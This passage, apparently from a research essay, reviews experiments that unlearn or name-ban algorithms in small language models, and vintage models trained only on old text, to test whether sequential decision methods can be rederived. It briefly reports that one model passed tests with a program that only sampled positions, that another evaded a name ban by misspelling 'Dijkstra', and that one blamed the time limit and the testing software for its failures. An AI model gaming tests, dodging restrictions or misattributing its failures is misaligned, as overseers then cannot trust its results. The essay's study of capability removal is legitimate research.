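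The team also read every program that passed the tests, because an incorrect one can pass by luck. When asked to find the item that fills more than half of a list, Gemma submitted a program that checked up to 64 positions chosen by a fixed pseudorandom rule. The program passed the tests but would fail on a list built to defeat it.

Nine of the 20 algorithms were not recovered by any of the three models without hints. These included the Knuth–Morris–Pratt word search, which Yang had suggested as a target. Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved the word-search task in every attempt before unlearning and in none afterwards.

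Difficulty explains much of the pattern. A contest site rates the difficulty of practice problems for 18 of the algorithms. Between them, the models recovered 11 of the 12 easier algorithms and none of the six harder ones. The exception was the majority vote algorithm, which is simple to explain. It solves the list task by keeping one candidate and a counter. The counter goes up when the next item matches the candidate and down when it doesn't, and the candidate changes when the counter reaches zero.

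### The four that use dynamic programming

These four algorithms use the same kind of recursion as the Bellman equation, without chance:

- **Kadane's algorithm** finds the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum. The best run ending at a given number is that number plus the best run ending just before it, if that run is worth adding. For 3, −5, 4, 2, the best sums ending at each number are 3, −2, 4 and 6, so the answer is 6.
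- **The DAG algorithm** finds the shortest routes from one starting point through a directed acyclic graph, which is a network of one-way roads where no route ever returns to a place it has left. It handles the places in order, so each distance is final before a later place needs it.
- **Floyd–Warshall** finds the shortest routes between all pairs of places by allowing one more place as a possible stopover at each stage.
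- **Bellman–Ford** finds the shortest routes from one place in a network that may contain loops, by updating the distances repeatedly until they settle. It belongs to the family of methods that Shimbel, Moore and Bellman each presented in the 1950s.

The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded without hints, before and after unlearning.

| Algorithm | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Gemma-4-12B |
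| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kadane | 100.0 → 96.1 | 99.2 → 82.8 | 98.4 → 98.4 |
| DAG | 58.6 → 70.3 | 21.9 → 28.1 | 87.5 → 93.8 |
| Floyd–Warshall | 74.2 → 42.2 | 51.6 → 0.8 | 90.6 → 96.9 |
| Bellman–Ford | 86.7 → 22.7 | 100.0 → 0.0 | 93.8 → 34.4 |
| Average of all 20 | 80.7 → 30.1 | 38.0 → 6.6 | 80.3 → 35.2 |

Qwen3-4B-Thinking revealed nothing about Kadane's algorithm on any test question after unlearning, but then wrote a correct version in 96% of its attempts. Either the model worked out the recursion from its general knowledge of programming, or the unlearning only stopped it from talking about the algorithm.

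The DAG result matters more for planning, because any decision problem with a last day and no randomness can be represented as a network of this kind. Each combination of state and day is a place, each action is a road, and the action's cost is the road's length. A model that solves the task therefore does the same calculation as the backward method, but in the other direction. All three models did slightly better on the task after unlearning than before.

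Bellman–Ford was much harder to recover. A network with loops has no final step to work backward from, so the solver has to see that repeating the same update will converge on the answer, as it does for the endless commute. These small models rarely found this idea without help. A general hint about the approach raised their success rates to 41%, 84% and 81%.

### What the unlearning results can't settle

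Zhao and colleagues treat the success rates after unlearning as rough upper limits on the models' ability to invent the algorithms, since some knowledge probably survived. But the rates could also understate that ability. For Dijkstra's algorithm, another way of finding shortest routes, the scoring model was instructed to withhold the point from any answer that correctly described the algorithm's core mechanism, even as "a fresh derivation". The training therefore penalized the model for deriving the algorithm as well as for remembering it.

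To reduce this problem, the team kept the programming tasks out of the unlearning data. They also note that step-by-step hints raised the two reasoning models' average success to about 73%, so the models could still write the code. That is good evidence against a general reluctance to touch the subject. It is weaker evidence about derivation, because a model following hints doesn't have to work out the steps itself.

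Removing a single algorithm also leaves related algorithms in place. In one attempt, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, after unlearning Dijkstra's algorithm, first submitted a program that treated every road as equally long, then tried Bellman–Ford, which was too slow. In the fourth round, it arrived at the idea of repeatedly scanning the unfinished places for the nearest one, which is Dijkstra's method. In another attempt, it kept submitting Bellman–Ford until the twentieth round, then suggested that the problem's time limit was a mistake. In both attempts, the model could still work from Bellman–Ford, a complete dynamic programming method. A model that had lost the whole forget closure of dynamic programming would have had much more to rederive.

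"Never recovered" also means only that 128 attempts failed. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would fail all 128 more than a quarter of the time. More attempts might help more than longer ones. Without feedback, the models wrote less in each round and sometimes gave up or blamed the testing software. Feedback from a copy of the same model raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average success from 20.5% to 30.1%, and feedback from a stronger model raised it to 36.6%, but the model recovered exactly half of the algorithms in all three conditions. Once it had started in the wrong direction, it mostly spent further rounds refining the wrong idea.

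The models are also small by the standards of late 2026, and the team did not apply unlearning to any model larger than 12 billion parameters. They ran the unlearning only once for each pair of model and algorithm, so the variation between runs is unknown.

### Banning only the name

Zhao and colleagues also tried a much lighter intervention. They tried to stop the model from writing an algorithm's name, without changing its parameters. They let the model attempt the problems, used another model to pick out the algorithm names it wrote, checked the list by hand, and blocked the first token of each name. Qwen3-4B-Thinking got around the block on "Dijkstra" by writing "Dijsktra" and then "DJikstra", so the team repeated the process for up to three rounds.

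This experiment included two larger models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. The ban lowered average success in all four:

| Model | Names allowed | Names banned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.7% | 57.9% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 80.3% | 48.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 93.8% | 75.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98.6% | 77.8% |

Some of the loss is a side effect of banning common tokens. The 42 tokens banned for Dijkstra's algorithm in Qwen3-4B-Thinking include the single letters "d" and "f", which programmers often use as variable names. Across the four models, the bans lowered scores by 3.7 points on a separate programming test and by 6 points on a mathematics contest. But these side effects are too small to explain all of the average 23-point drop on the algorithms themselves.

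Performance fell most on the harder algorithms. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's success rate on Pollard's rho, a method for factoring large numbers, fell from 75% to zero. The model did about as well as before on Kadane, DAG and Floyd–Warshall, but fell from 86.7% to 66.4% on Bellman–Ford. Gemma-4-12B lost between 16 and 34 percentage points on each of these four algorithms. Even so, the lowest score any of the four models had on a dynamic programming task was 43.8%, for Gemma-4-31B on Bellman–Ford.

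A similar effect appears outside programming. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a model with 20 billion parameters had to identify which of two rival explanations in a scientific dispute reinterpreted the existing theory. Three disputes came from history, such as the one between Einstein and Lorentz over the aether, and two were invented. The model chose correctly 87% of the time with the real names and 48% of the time with every name replaced, about the same as guessing. However, it got the Einstein-Lorentz dispute right every time even without the names. The sample was only 60 trials, but the result fits the idea that names help a model retrieve what it has read.

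The experiments help show how much of a present-day model's skill at textbook algorithms is recall, but their figures are not a good forecast of what a name filter would do. A model under a name ban has learned its methods together with their names, and the ban takes away its usual way of finding them. A model trained after a name filter would have learned the recursion without the names, so it would probably depend on them less.

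### Models that stop reading in 1913 or 1930

Vintage models should avoid incomplete unlearning because they were never trained on the later work. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. Its training data could include Pascal's solution to the gamblers' problem, Cayley's lottery and a great deal about the calculus of variations, but should include nothing by Massé, Wald or Bellman, and nothing about Pontryagin's principle.

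Talkie would also lack linear programming, the Robbins–Monro averaging technique and all computer programs, which a model trained today on filtered text would have. If talkie rederived the Bellman equation anyway, that would be strong evidence that a filtered model could too, but a failure would be only weak evidence that a filtered model couldn't.

So far, talkie's inventions are modest. Levine and colleagues gave vintage models of several sizes a standard test of writing short Python programs, with a few worked examples in the prompt and 100 tries per problem. The models did far worse than equivalent models trained on web text, though they improved slowly with size. All their correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. For the best one, the model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing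 a plus sign to a minus. That suggests some grasp of how to undo an operation, but it is much simpler than coming up with the idea of assigning a value to every state.

Training on modern examples closes much of the gap in coding. *talkie 1930 coder*, a version of the model that a developer fine-tuned on 100,000 records of software agents at work, solves about 4.5% of 446 real programming tasks, or about 20 per run. *talkie web coder* reports that talkie's twin, which has the same architecture but was pretrained on web text, solves about 5.8% after coding fine-tuning. The scores vary enough between runs that the difference may be chance. Both scores are low, and the 1930 model was trained on modern code to reach its score, so this is evidence about how fast a model can relearn coding from examples, not about whether it can reinvent it.

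### Leaks from the future

A vintage model is useful for this purpose only if its training text contains nothing written after its cutoff date, and some later text usually gets in. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws. *Introducing talkie* reports that the model can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, even though the developers had filtered the text with a classifier for anachronistic phrases. Old books can contain modern introductions or footnotes, and library catalogues sometimes give the wrong date.

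Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of text dated between 1700 and 1913. The model had still learned about the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both leaks to the catalogue, which sometimes dated a long-running series by the year it began, so a volume from the 1960s could be dated to the nineteenth century.

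This kind of mistake is especially awkward for sequential decision theory because mathematical journals stay in print for so long. Bellman's 1954 survey of dynamic programming appeared in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*, which has had that name since 1894. A single misdated run of that journal would give a vintage model Bellman's own account of the theory.

Luo and colleagues measured leakage by asking vintage models about historical events. The chat version of talkie gave a correct date and description for 34.5% of events before its cutoff and for none of the 1,025 events after it. Under a looser test that ignored the date, it showed knowledge of 0.9% of the later events. TypewriterLM's figures were similarly low. These results suggest that little leaked overall, but they can't rule out a leak on one subject, since a model that recalls only a third of the famous events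 from before its cutoff would seldom recall something that appeared once in its training data. Asking the model about optimal policies and stock control would be a better check for leaked sequential decision theory.

Later stages of training can also introduce modern ideas. The developers of talkie used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to judge talkie's replies and hold practice conversations with it. Luo and colleagues were more careful, fine-tuning TypewriterLM on answers built only from words in a pre-1913 source passage, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this".

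### How a vintage model could be tested on decisions

No one seems to have published a test of a vintage model on a sequential decision problem. Such a test would be easy to set up, because Cayley's lottery and Massé's reservoir can be stated in ordinary words and a short program can solve a small version of either. The wording would affect the score. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a modern common-sense test in nineteenth-century prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while a modern 4-billion-parameter model's fell from 66% to 54%. A question about a "policy" that maximizes "expected discounted reward" would therefore put a model whose training data ends in 1930 at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to mathematics.

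The training cutoff would also matter. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on Polish models built from text before 1918, lists several other families of vintage models. One of them, the 4-billion-parameter Ranke-4B, comes in versions with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. The 1946 version's training data would end just after Massé's work and a few years before Bellman's, while the 1913 version's would include Cayley's work but not Massé's or Bellman's. Comparing the two would show whether training on a few special cases helps a model find the next one.

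The closest existing attempt is in physics. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a model that first read text from before 1900 and was then trained by reinforcement learning to explain why experiments such as the photoelectric effect contradict the physics it knows. Rewarding good explanations gives the model hints about what they look like, so this task is easier than inventing quantum theory unaided. According to the related page *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version of the base model had read some later text, and its developer had to build a separate version without it.

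Today's vintage models are probably too weak for a negative result to mean much. On an easy set of school science questions, talkie scores 56% and TypewriterLM 43%, compared with 77% for the modern 4-billion-parameter model. Poor scanning is part of the reason. According to *Introducing talkie*, a model trained on raw machine transcriptions of old books learns only about 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, and equations are presumably harder to scan than prose. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues said they were training a much larger model, comparable to GPT-3, for release that summer. They estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

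### Discoveries by models that have read everything

The largest models of 2026 are far more capable than any model in these experiments. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) mention in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that while they were working on the paper, frontier models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, and to a construction in which the equations of fluid flow break down in finite time. Nobody had solved these problems before, so the models can't have remembered the answers.

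Deriving the Bellman equation is much easier than obtaining such results. A system that can settle the Jacobian conjecture would very likely still be able to derive the equation if a fraction of a percent of its training data were removed.

But these models had read the Bellman equation many times, along with thousands of worked examples of it, so asking them to derive it would test their memory. Their new theorems show that they can combine and extend what they know, but not how much of that skill depends on having seen particular patterns. Describing a problem in terms of states and working back from the end may be one of those patterns, since it is common in computer science, probability and algorithm design. A filter that removed this pattern thoroughly would also change the model's reasoning, perhaps only slightly.

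Uzunoglu and colleagues distinguish *arbitrary* facts, such as the year a novel came out, from *systematic* facts, which follow from rules, such as which of two decimals is larger. A model has to read arbitrary facts but can work out systematic ones. In their view, most discoveries fall in between, where the known facts make a statement plausible but don't settle whether it is true.

The Bellman equation is systematic in this sense. The hard part is thinking of it, which a theory of how likely a statement is to be true doesn't measure. The theory does apply to the guesses a model would make on the way. If a tenth of the plausible candidates are true, the model should expect about nine false ones for every discovery. Checking nine false candidates may take nine experiments in materials science, but a computer can quickly check nine candidate recursions.

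They also trained models to propose chemical formulas and DNA changes, then counted how often the proposals matched real results from after the training data ended. Models discovered more when more of the facts in their training data appeared exactly once. This complicates filtering, because a leaky filter leaves isolated mentions of this kind, such as a recursion in one paper and an unusual stock rule in another. It is unknown whether scattered mentions of a method would help a model generalize in the same way, because a method is not one of a long list of similar facts.

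### Learning the method without reading about it

A model might also acquire the methods of sequential decision theory by solving decision problems, as animals apparently do, and ordinary text might help it. Zeng and colleagues' models learned about zero faster after training on English. They ask whether the models had transferred a concept such as "nothing" from language to arithmetic, but they didn't investigate this. The equivalent concepts for planning would be saving for later and keeping options open, which appear in text that a filter for mathematics wouldn't remove.

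More direct evidence comes from a 2024 study in which Can Demircan and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 3 70B simple tasks where it chose actions and saw the rewards in its prompt. They examined the model's internal activity with sparse autoencoders, the tool Rathi and Radford used to find medical tokens. Some of the features they found closely tracked the reward prediction error, which dopamine neurons signal in monkeys. Interfering with these features disrupted the model's estimates of what each action was worth.

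Nobody trained the model to compute this error. It learned to predict text, and it seems to have developed the computation because it helps to predict what a learner will do next. But the training text included textbooks on reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show how much the model learned from descriptions of the method and how much it learned from records of people and animals making choices. Repeating the analysis on a vintage model would help to distinguish the two.

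Machines have also found new learning rules without using text. In 2025, a Google DeepMind team reported in *Nature* that a program had discovered a reinforcement learning rule by training many agents in many simulated environments and gradually changing the rule to increase the reward they earned. The discovered rule outperformed every human-designed one on a standard set of Atari games. Computation can therefore supply the practical knowledge that is hardest to derive on paper, such as how to keep learning stable. But the researchers had to know enough reinforcement learning to build the search, and they had the computing power to run it. A filtered model would have to think of the search itself, and someone would have to give it the computing power.
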